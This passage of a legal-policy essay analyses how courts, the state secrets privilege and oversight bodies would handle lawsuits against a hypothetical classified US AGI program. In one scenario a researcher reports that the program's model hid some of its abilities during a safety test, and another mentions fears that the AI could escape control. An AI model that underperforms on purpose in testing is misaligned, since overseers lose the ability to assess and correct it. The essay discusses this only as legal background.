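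Official reports record five applications for the procedure in the act's first year, eleven in its second, and more than 50 in the first five years. That is few for a country's civil courts, but each case can involve an allegation as serious as torture. Readers can't tell from these figures how many of the cases would have settled, as Mohamed's did, without the procedure.

Some of the strongest criticism has come from special advocates. In 2011, 57 of the 69 then appointed signed a response that called closed procedures inherently unfair and opposed the government's plan to extend them to civil cases. They complained that they could rarely call their own evidence or learn how the excluded party would answer a secret allegation. Lord Kerr wrote in *Al Rawi* that "evidence which has been insulated from challenge may positively mislead". Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge who reviewed the act for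 the government, recommended better support for special advocates. His review was meant to cover the act's first five years but appeared only in 2022.

### Bills to reform the privilege

Some members of Congress have tried to give American civil courts procedures like CIPA's. Senators Edward Kennedy and Arlen Specter introduced the State Secrets Protection Act in 2008, and both chambers had versions the next year. The House version came two days after the Obama administration disappointed reformers by standing by its predecessor's secrecy claims, according to a critical statement on Common Dreams (2009). In remarks quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *CRS on the Classified Information Procedures Act* (2009), Senator Russ Feingold argued that CIPA had already shown courts could "move litigation forward" without disclosing all the evidence.

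The bills would have required judges to examine the disputed evidence, which *Reynolds* discourages. If the privilege applied, the judge would ask whether a summary, a redacted document or an admission could replace the secret. If the government refused to provide a workable substitute, the judge would decide the disputed issue against it. The 2009 Senate bill still allowed dismissal if no substitute was possible and the defendant would lose a valid defense, so it would have applied the stricter rule of *In re Sealed Case* nationwide.

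The judiciary committees approved the Senate bill in 2008 and the House bill in 2009, but neither chamber held a vote. Representative Jerrold Nadler later introduced another bill, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *State Secrets Protection Act Introduced in House*, that also called for judges to assess each claim independently and consider substitutes. Congress has not passed any version. In November 2024 the Congressional Research Service still listed a civil version of CIPA as an option for lawmakers, and no such bill is reported to have advanced in the current Congress.

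### Objections to giving judges more

The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit discovery but a poor reason to keep documents from judges. Every additional reader adds some risk, but a judge who reads a file alone in a secure room creates much less than lawyers questioning a witness, as happened in the A-12 case. Reagan quotes the D.C. Circuit's 1989 view that a trial judge could "police the litigation" without compromising security.

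President Ford vetoed the 1974 amendments to the Freedom of Information Act partly because he thought judges lacked the expertise to decide what should be secret. Judges seldom have to decide that outside suits under the Act. Reagan writes that courts can't overrule a classification decision. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA), a judge decides whether a defendant needs a fact and whether a summary conveys it fairly, which is close to what judges do with other evidence. A judge may still miss a detail that an enemy could combine with others, but the government drafts the summary and can leave that detail out.

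The fairness objection is harder to answer. NACDL's *Al-Hela v. Biden* describes a brief in which an association of criminal defense lawyers called ex parte evidence one of the core evils that due process guards against. The U.S. government answered in its *Al Hela en banc Redacted Govt Brief* (2021) that al-Hela had received far more than *Hamdi* required and had a meaningful chance to contest his detention. The judges sided with the government, but the strength of the case for secret evidence depends heavily on what would happen without it. If the government could not use secret evidence against a prisoner, it would have to prove its case openly or release him. A person suing over surveillance would probably have her case dismissed. She may reasonably prefer a judge who has read the file to no ruling at all, so the argument for secret evidence is much stronger in her case than in his.

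The executive also claims that the Constitution gives the president control over national security secrets. Attorney General Michael Mukasey objected to the 2008 bill partly on this ground. Some courts have said that the state secrets privilege has constitutional roots, and in *Egan* the Supreme Court traced the president's power over classified information to his role as commander in chief. But *Egan* left room for Congress to provide otherwise, and Congress has regulated the use of secrets in court since the 1970s. According to a Congressional Research Service report, CIPA, as the Second Circuit reads it, presupposes a privilege for classified information. Congress could similarly regulate the civil privilege without abolishing it.

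The constitutional claim is weakest against a rule like CIPA's, because the attorney general can always keep the secret and accept the penalty. It is stronger when the penalty would harm security. If a court shut down a lawful surveillance program because the government would not reveal how it worked, the plaintiff would have won with a false accusation. A reform could avoid this by letting the judge read the evidence before imposing any penalty, and by limiting the penalty to money.

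## Which suits against a classified AGI program could succeed

Congress has not passed those reforms, so anyone who sued over a classified AGI program today would face the existing rules. The result would depend heavily on who sued. A company that lost its chips to the program would know what had happened and could seek compensation, while a citizen who suspected surveillance might be unable to show that it had happened.

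Suppose the president has announced the program, the Department of Energy and the Pentagon run it with private contractors, and nearly everything else about it is secret. The table shows how six parties might fare against the main obstacles to a suit. "P" marks a step that courts have decided in a similar dispute, and "I" marks an inference from cases that differ in some important way. No court has ruled on such a program, so even the steps marked "P" depend on an analogy.

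| Party | Standing | Totten bar | Privilege and lost evidence | Remedy | Deference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid contractor | Clear (P) | Fatal if the contract is secret (I) | Fatal if the dispute depends on secret performance (P) | Money (P) | Little in a dispute over payment (I) |
| Company that lost a model, chips or inventions | Clear (P) | Unlikely to apply to an open seizure (I) | Serious if the company must prove secret use (P) | Compensation (P) | Strong on military need, weaker on legal power (P) |
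| Dismissed researcher | Clear (P) | Unlikely to apply if officials admit employing her (P) | Fatal to most claims about her work (P) | Reinstatement or back pay (P) | Nearly complete on security clearances (P) |
| Citizen who suspects surveillance | Usually fatal (P) | Possible (I) | Often fatal even with good public evidence (P) | An injunction, rarely damages (P) | Unclear, because few suits get this far (I) |
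| Neighbors or a state | Clear for pollution (P), doubtful for an AI disaster (I) | Possible (P) | Fatal inside the fence (P), less so outside it (I) | An injunction, rarely damages (P) | Strong on the need for secrecy (P) |
| Criminal defendant | Not required (P) | Does not apply (P) | Can cost the government its case (P) | Exclusion of evidence or dismissal of charges (P) | Limited on what a fair trial requires (I) |

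### The unpaid contractor

A company that built a data center for the program might sue the government for $300 million it says it is still owed. If the government admits that the contract exists, a judge could probably use delivery records and unclassified testimony to settle an ordinary dispute, such as whether the company finished the cooling system on time. This inference is safe because courts regularly hear disputes over defense contracts.

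The company would be much worse off if the contract were secret. It could argue that *Tenet v. Doe* limited the Totten bar to spying, which would exclude a contract to pour concrete. The government would cite the Ninth Circuit's broader reading in *Jeppesen* and would probably win, because a judgment for the company would confirm that a hidden facility exists.

Under *General Dynamics*, if the contract is public but the dispute is over secret performance, the court leaves the money with whoever already has it. A company accused of missing a classified target for its training software could keep what the government had already paid but could not collect the rest. A contractor is therefore likely to recover money in an ordinary contract dispute, but not in one over secret performance.

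### The company that lost its model or chips

If the government orders an AI company to hand over a copy of its best model, or diverts a shipment of its chips, the company can challenge the action by arguing that no law authorizes it, as the steel companies did in *Youngstown*. Judges have been fairly willing to decide whether the government has the legal power to act, even in wartime. If Congress had authorized the seizure, though, the company could probably win only compensation.

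If the government took a company's model for the program, the company would have a strong claim to compensation. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would probably count too, although that is an inference. Compensation depends on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. The company could therefore prove much of its claim from its own accounts, and the court would not need to know what the program did with the model.

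This advantage disappears if the government copies the technology secretly, because the company would face the same problem of proof as Geospatial Technology Associates. In *DTM Research v. AT&T* (2001), however, the Fourth Circuit let a company pursue a claim that AT&T had taken its data-mining technology, even though the government had successfully claimed the privilege over some evidence. *Privilege-Wise and Patent (and Trade Secret) Foolish?* (2009) criticizes another court for recognizing the privilege at all in *Crater v. Lucent*, a patent and trade secret suit between private companies.

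The government might also ruin a company without taking its property. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that a single government-controlled project could monopolize computing resources and so effectively ban anyone else from training frontier models. A company that still owned its models but could no longer buy enough chips to improve them would have a much weaker claim to compensation, because courts rarely treat the loss of a business opportunity as a taking.

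### Research that the government wants to keep secret

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already lets officials suppress some private technology. If the head of a defense agency thinks publishing a patent application would harm national security, the patent office must order the inventor to keep it secret and must withhold the patent. According to the Federation of American Scientists, 6,471 orders were in effect at the end of fiscal year 2024. The government imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 in fiscal year 2023. None of the new orders fell into the category for private inventors, down from 25.

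The Invention Secrecy Act gives inventors a better route to court than most people with a grievance against a secret program have. An inventor subject to a secrecy order can claim compensation for the harm the order causes and for the government's use of the invention, starting with an application to the agency that asked for secrecy. In *Halpern v. United States*, the government argued that an inventor could not sue while the order was in force. The Second Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a right to compensation would mean little if the inventor had to wait until the government no longer wanted secrecy.

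The right to compensation under the Invention Secrecy Act has limits. FindLaw's *IP Matter Involving Suit Against US Under Invention Secrecy Act* (2010) describes *Hornback v. United States*, in which the Federal Circuit held that the act covers wrongful government use during the secrecy period and damage caused by the secrecy order. Hornback had sought payment for later use and lost. An AI company would also struggle to prove how much it could have earned from a training method it was forbidden to show customers.

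More importantly, the act applies to patent applications, and AI companies can avoid filing them by keeping their methods as trade secrets. To classify private AI research more widely, the government would need a law closer to the Atomic Energy Act, which makes nuclear information secret automatically, even if a private citizen works it out alone. The Atomic Energy Act itself would cover an AGI program only where the program used or produced such information, for instance by training a model on warhead designs.

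In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tested its power to block publication of privately assembled nuclear information. The Progressive, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and said he had relied on public sources and interviews. Judge Robert Warren barred publication. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers case, partly because Congress had expressly authorized injunctions to protect nuclear secrets, and he thought a mistaken ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war. The government dropped the case after another newspaper, the Press Connection, printed a letter containing similar information.

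*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) calls *United States v. Progressive* (1979) the only case in which a court has squarely addressed information that is secret from birth, and notes that it does not bind other courts. The case is also weaker support for suppressing AI research than for suppressing bomb designs, because the government had direct evidence of what a hydrogen bomb does and a statute that provided for injunctions. To suppress a paper on training methods, officials would have to rely on a forecast that somebody might use the methods to build a dangerous system. A company that had never agreed to secrecy would therefore have a good chance of publishing its own research, though this is an inference. The state secrets privilege would not help the government much, because the government would be the plaintiff and would have to justify the restraint.

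### The dismissed researcher

Suppose a researcher in the program reports that the model hid some of its abilities during a safety test, and her manager revokes her clearance and dismisses her. She has an obvious injury, and after *Webster v. Doe* she can bring constitutional claims if officials admit that they employed her. But *Egan* discourages judges from reviewing why a clearance was revoked, and an employer can cite the lost clearance to justify dismissing her.

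A discrimination claim would avoid some of that deference but face the state secrets privilege instead. In *Abilt v. CIA*, a covert employee alleged that the agency had denied him overseas assignments because of his narcolepsy. Elsea and Liu explain that the Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of his suit in 2017, even though he argued that the CIA could explain its decisions without revealing secrets. The court reasoned that his lawyer would be entitled to test that explanation by cross-examination, which would risk exposing secrets.

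The researcher could not avoid this by relying on what she remembers. In *Doe v. CIA* (2009), the wife of a former CIA employee already knew some of the facts the agency wanted to protect, but the Second Circuit held that she had no right to use them to oppose the agency's claim of privilege. By the same reasoning, a judge could stop the AGI researcher from describing the safety test, even in a sealed filing.

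She might do better if the government delayed. In *Roule v. Petraeus* (2012), another discrimination suit by a former covert CIA employee, the agency asked the judge for a pause while officials decided whether to claim the privilege. The judge refused and let discovery continue, with redactions and pseudonyms to protect classified facts. The ruling gave the plaintiff more time for discovery, but it would not have protected him against a later claim of privilege.

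The researcher would probably lose any claim that requires a court to examine her work, but she might win a simpler one, such as a claim for unpaid wages. Federal law forbids retaliation against intelligence employees who report wrongdoing through approved channels, but it leaves enforcement largely to the executive branch. If the law covered her agency, her complaint would normally go to an inspector general. Publishing her account would be riskier still. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take all the profits from a former CIA officer's book because he had published it without the review he had agreed to, even though the government did not claim that the book contained classified information.

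### The citizen who suspects AI surveillance

A citizen who thinks the program is analyzing her messages is in the same position as the plaintiffs in *Clapper v. Amnesty*, who lost for lack of standing. She will probably lose too unless officials confirm that they collected her data.

One question is whether a citizen is injured if software reads her messages but no person does. The Second Circuit's reasoning about phone records in *ACLU v. Clapper* suggests that she is, and it should cover collection for training too. Another question is whether the AI's analysis counts as a search that needs a warrant. The trial judge in *Hasbajrami* held that agents' searches of stored messages do need one. By analogy, a system that continuously reads everything in a database might be searching everyone whose messages are in it. Both points are inferences, and neither helps a citizen who cannot show that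 her messages are in the database.

AI can also reveal a great deal without intercepting anything. Guariglia's June statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* (2026), points out that agencies can combine social media posts, purchased location data and conventional intelligence. He warns that the public might never learn of an AI system's illegal acts, mistakes or hallucinations (confident false statements). If an agency bought the data lawfully, a citizen would have to persuade a judge that combining it invaded her privacy, and she might not know it had been combined.

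A 2026 Senate bill, S. 4402, would require reports on AI systems with access to data collected under FISA. According to the text published by the U.S. Congress, each report would also state whether the FISC had issued any orders or opinions about the system. The reports would go to congressional committees, so the citizen still could not use them to prove standing, but they could prompt a member of Congress to ask the questions she cannot.

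### Neighbors and a state

People who live near the program's data centers, or the state government, would know about the noise and smoke. The closest precedent concerns a secret Air Force site near Groom Lake, Nevada, known as Area 51. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, former workers and their families said that the government had burned hazardous waste there in open trenches in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and that the fumes caused cancers, breathing trouble and rashes.

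The plaintiffs brought two suits under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on hazardous waste. One accused the Air Force of violating it. Air Force Secretary Sheila Widnall claimed the state secrets privilege over ten categories of information, including "security sensitive environmental data". The trial judge accepted that the plaintiffs had a compelling need for the evidence but ruled that they could not have it. Without it, they could not prove that the site had ever held any hazardous waste.

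Rymer (1998), in *Kasza v. Browner*, upheld that result for the Ninth Circuit. The judges read the Air Force's classified statements in camera and accepted its mosaic argument, though the plaintiffs thought it absurd to treat the existence of waste as a state secret. They concluded that the "very subject matter" of the suit was a state secret. The waste law has its own procedure for secrecy, under which the president can exempt a federal site. Rymer held that this procedure did not replace the privilege, because Congress had not clearly said that it did.

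The other suit accused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) of failing to inspect the site. It achieved more, although the plaintiffs did not formally win it. After they sued, the EPA inspected the site between December 1994 and March 1995, the Air Force completed an inventory of its waste, and the two agencies agreed on future compliance. The Ninth Circuit therefore held that the inspection claims were moot, meaning a court had nothing left to order. Rymer acknowledged that the EPA had acted because of the lawsuit.

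The trial judge had also ruled that the waste law required the EPA to publish the reports unless the president granted an exemption. President Clinton granted one in September 1995, but it covered only rules that would require disclosing classified information, so the Air Force still had to handle its waste lawfully. Each exemption lasts a year, and President Bush issued a later one (The White House, 2002). The Las Vegas Sun's *Toxic data at Area 51 ruled confidential* describes a separate opinion by Judge Wallace Tashima, who agreed that secrecy was proper but thought it should require an order from the president, not a subordinate's declaration. That would have made an elected official responsible for the decision. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 1998.

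A suit about chemicals stored inside the program's buildings would probably fail under *Kasza*. Neighbors would have a better case about pollution that crossed the fence, because they could measure it with their own equipment. The government might reply that emissions from its generators reveal how much electricity the program uses, and so how large its models are. A judge who followed *Kasza* could accept that argument, but the government would find it harder to claim secrecy for emissions that anyone can sample. The suit would probably lead to an inspection or a settlement and make little information public.

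A state or its residents might instead sue to stop the program because they fear that its AI could escape control. The nearest precedent is *Sancho v. Department of Energy* (2010), in which the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. The plaintiffs feared that the collider might create a black hole, but the court held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing. A plaintiff today could cite far more expert concern about AI than physicists ever expressed about the collider. But to show that this particular program was close to a disaster, she would probably need its secret test results.

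People harmed in an accident would have standing to sue, but they might not be able to recover damages. The Federal Tort Claims Act does not allow suits over officials' policy judgments. In *Allen v. United States* (1987), an appeals court relied on that exception to overturn awards to people who said fallout from nuclear tests in Nevada had caused their cancers. Congress created a compensation program three years later. A suit against a contractor might also fail. Elsea and Liu describe *White v. Raytheon* (2008), in which the widow of a Navy pilot sued the maker of the Patriot missile that had killed him. The judge thought she might be able to prove her case without secret evidence, but dismissed it because Raytheon could not defend itself fairly without revealing secrets.

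### The criminal defendant

A defendant charged after the program's AI identified him as a spy has the best chance of getting a judge to examine the system. He doesn't have to prove standing, and under CIPA the government may lose its case if it withholds information he needs for his defense.

The defendant's main difficulty is finding out that AI was involved. FISA's requirement to notify defendants does not mention the software that analyzed the material. Prosecutors might also rely only on evidence that agents gathered later by ordinary means. A summary from Senator Lee's office says current law bars the use of Section 702 material against Americans in criminal cases, with exceptions for national security, certain serious crimes and cases in which the FBI gets a FISA court order. A spying charge would fall within the national security exception.

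If the defendant learns about the system, he could ask for its error rate, its training data and the reasons it singled him out. Courts have handled similar requests about commercial software. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court required a company to let a murder defendant's experts examine the source code of its DNA analysis program under a protective order. Classified software is more sensitive than a trade secret, but cleared counsel and experts could examine it under a similar order.

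A judge would then have to decide whether a summary under CIPA gave the defendant substantially the same ability to defend himself. An admission that the system wrongly flags one person in twenty might be enough if prosecutors used the system only to find him. It would not be enough if the system's output were the main evidence that he was a spy, because he would need to show why the system was wrong in his case. This distinction is an inference from how CIPA works with other secrets. The judge would probably make a substantive ruling on the evidence, although the defendant might still be convicted, as Moalin was.

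### What AI adds to the problem

In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, law professor Ashley Deeks summarizes her 2025 book of the same name. She argues that national security decisions are already a black box because officials make them in secret, and that many AI systems are another because even their programmers cannot easily explain how they reach a result. When an agency uses such a system in secret, outsiders cannot see the decision, and its officials cannot fully explain it.

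This would affect a lawsuit even if the judge could see the classified file. Judges normally ask an agency what it knew and why it acted. An official who followed a model's recommendation might answer only that the model had usually been right. *Losing public law values*, the Miller Center's excerpt from the book, adds that government lawyers may be unable to trace the data a contractor used to train a system, or to tell whether it was collected unlawfully. It also predicts that judges will rarely assign responsibility for an AI system's errors, because they are unfamiliar with the technology and defer to the executive.

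The rulings on Anthropic only partly support that prediction, because the judges drew opposite conclusions from Claude's opacity. Opacity gives a judge who is inclined to defer another reason to do so, but it does not always lead to deference.

Deeks's account faces a serious objection. Human reasoning is opaque too, and an official can forget, lie or invent a reason afterwards. An AI system can record every input and output. An investigator can also run it again on the same facts, or change one fact to see whether the result changes, which nobody can do with an intelligence analyst. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could therefore make government easier to review.

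Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" for each important system. It would record the system's purpose, training data, test results, known failures and the official responsible for it, with a log of every change. If an update substantially altered the system's decisions, the agency would have to give notice and explain it. Judges would ask whether the agency had audited the model properly, not whether the model had reasoned correctly. If the audit was proper, they would presume that the technical part of the decision was reasonable. Caputo calls this "deference to audit". Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal spending for Congress, could check the agency's own auditors.

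The proposal is mainly for ordinary decisions that people know about and can challenge, such as who receives disability benefits. In a classified program, the dossier would be secret, and the government could claim the state secrets privilege over it. Caputo also acknowledges that a model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with why it acted. A log is useful only if the agency keeps it, which the FBI failed to do for some of its Section 702 searches.

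Still, the objection weakens the more pessimistic version of Deeks's argument. Secrecy can block review of either an AI system or a human official, but once a judge has access, the AI may well be easier to test. *Democracy and Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal 2026) favors building the principles of judicial review into AI systems from the start. A classified AGI program would be a good place to do this, because designing complete logs into a new system is much easier than reconstructing its decisions for a court years later.

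### How quickly courts could act

*FBI v. Fazaga* began in February 2011, according to CAIR, and is still unresolved more than fifteen years later. Anthropic, by contrast, won a preliminary injunction 17 days after it sued, according to *Judge blocks Pentagon's punitive measures against 'supply chain risk' Anthropic* (Washington Examiner, 2026). The same judge issued the final ruling after 171 days. Anthropic lost its other case in the D.C. Circuit, which took 200 days to decide it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026).

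The comparison is a little unfair because *Fazaga* has been to the Supreme Court twice, while Anthropic's cases may continue for years. But secrecy explains most of the difference at the trial stage. Lin could read the government's whole justification quickly, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California began its analysis by noting that "[t]he record is slim." The parties in *Fazaga* have spent most of their time arguing about whether a court may hear the case. To get an early injunction, a plaintiff has to show she will probably win, which is very hard when the other side has the evidence and won't disclose it.

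Even 171 days is a long time in AI development. An agency could train, use and replace a model before a judge ruled, then argue that the case was moot because it no longer used the old system. *Kasza* shows how a change after the plaintiff sues can end a case, but the Supreme Court has since made that tactic harder. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government removed a man from the No Fly List and said that it would not relist him based on what it then knew. The Court unanimously let his suit continue because the government had not shown that it would never repeat the conduct he complained of. A plaintiff could use *Fikre* to argue that replacing a surveillance model with a new version does not end the dispute.

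### Foreign partners

The United States would have stronger claims of secrecy if it built AGI jointly with allies, for example with British researchers and Dutch chipmaking equipment. In *Zubaydah*, the Supreme Court accepted that confirming a foreign partner's role could damage trust even when the press had already reported it. Officials could make the same argument about an ally that contributed data, researchers or a data center site, and could add that the ally might withdraw and leave the program unable to continue. Executive Order 13526 also presumes that unauthorized disclosure of foreign government information damages national security.

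An ally's involvement would make it harder to separate the secret evidence from the rest. A contractor suing over a late shipment of chips might have to reveal where the chips came from, and therefore which government approved the export. Applying *Zubaydah* to such a suit is an inference, since that case concerned a secret prison and cooperation between intelligence services. The argument would also be weaker if the ally had publicly announced its role, because much of the secrecy it depends on would be gone.

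Partners could make the program more accountable in other ways. Deeks regards foreign allies as a check on the executive because they sometimes see classified activities and can refuse to help. Their courts may also be less deferential than American ones. In 2010 an English appeals court published a short summary of American intelligence about Binyam Mohamed's treatment, although the British government warned that Washington might share less with it afterwards. American officials could cite that episode as a reason to keep a partner's role out of American courts or to tell the partner very little.

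### A special court for the program

Congress could create a court like the FISC to review the program in secret. In 2013, after the killing of Anwar al-Aulaqi, senators discussed a similar court for drone strikes, but Congress never created it. A court for AGI would remove the problems of standing and privilege, because the government would have to apply to the court before it acted.

Deeks expects the FISC to ask about an AI system's training data and error rates when the government relies on the system to justify surveillance. Patel (2025), who works on national security at the Brennan Center, doubts it would ask unprompted and suggests in *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* that Congress require disclosure of both. Patel also proposes using the court's yearly Section 702 reviews to examine AI, and reviewing its important AI opinions for publication. The yearly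 reviews would need a new law now that Section 702 has lapsed.

The FISC's dependence on what agencies tell it would be an even greater weakness in a court for AGI. Its judges would need their own engineers, a security-cleared lawyer to argue against the government, and direct access to the program's logs. They would also need a legal standard. Judges could reasonably decide whether the program had trained on unlawfully collected messages, exceeded a size limit set by Congress, or skipped a required test, but they would be poorly placed to decide whether a new model was safe enough to build.

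Requiring a court's permission to train a larger model would also raise a constitutional problem, because federal courts decide legal disputes. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's orders fit that role because they resemble search warrants, but permission to train a model looks more like a license, which an agency would normally grant. Congress could reduce the problem by limiting the court to questions about Americans' data, or by letting a designated opponent sue to enforce the program's rules, though a court might doubt whether that opponent had standing.

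### A framework statute

Deeks puts most of her hopes in Congress. She proposes a framework statute for high-risk national security AI, modeled on the covert action law, which requires the president to approve an operation and report it to the intelligence committees. In a lecture described in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026), she suggested that the president should have to approve high-risk uses. She also favors regular reports and a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent staff.

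Requiring the president's approval would make clear who was responsible, as Tashima wanted in *Kasza*. But the covert action law does not give citizens a right to sue, so a law modeled on it would not help any of the civil plaintiffs. Patel objects on practical grounds that reporting rules for covert action are written for separate operations that officials can count, while an AI system may run all day and produce thousands of results. Congress would have to decide which results matter.

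A statute that involved the courts would have to specify who could sue and what a judge could award. It would also have to explicitly allow judges to read and use privileged evidence, because *Kasza* and *Fazaga* both held that the privilege survives a statute that does not clearly displace it. The government would probably object that the privilege is partly constitutional, which the Constitutional Accountability Center disputed when it supported the plaintiffs in *Fazaga*. A deadline for rulings would also help, because an agency could quickly replace the model in dispute.

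### Leaving it to Congress and inspectors general

Some people would rely mainly on overseers outside the courts. Congress can refuse to fund a program, and its committees can examine all of it, while a judge sees only the part a plaintiff challenges. O'Keefe (2026) argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that approval in advance is at least as important as review afterwards, because AI can act so quickly and on such a large scale. He would bar the government from using advanced AI in areas such as domestic intelligence and criminal investigation until Congress passed a law approving the particular system. A new congressional office, with cleared staff and secure computers, would help members assess classified proposals.

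This would be a stronger check than a report to a committee, because a proposal would fail if Congress did not act. But it would apply late in an AGI program, since O'Keefe would let agencies develop and test systems without approval so that they had something specific to propose. If the main danger came from building the system rather than using it on the public, Congress would vote after the danger had begun. He also concedes that Congress is gridlocked. Patel is doubtful because members of both parties see AI as essential to competition with China and may not want to look for problems.

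Inspectors general can read classified files and interview staff without proving standing, and they can find facts that a court would never see, as Horowitz did in the Carter Page case. But they work inside the executive branch and cannot order a program to stop. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

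An independent board of experts, which Deeks also suggests, would now be harder to protect from dismissal. Caputo reports that in *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. The ruling is a good reason not to leave the program entirely to overseers whom the president can dismiss. It does not affect judges, who have life tenure, or the GAO, which works for Congress. Without running the program, judges could enforce a few specific duties, such as keeping complete logs, giving auditors access to them and reporting failed tests to Congress.
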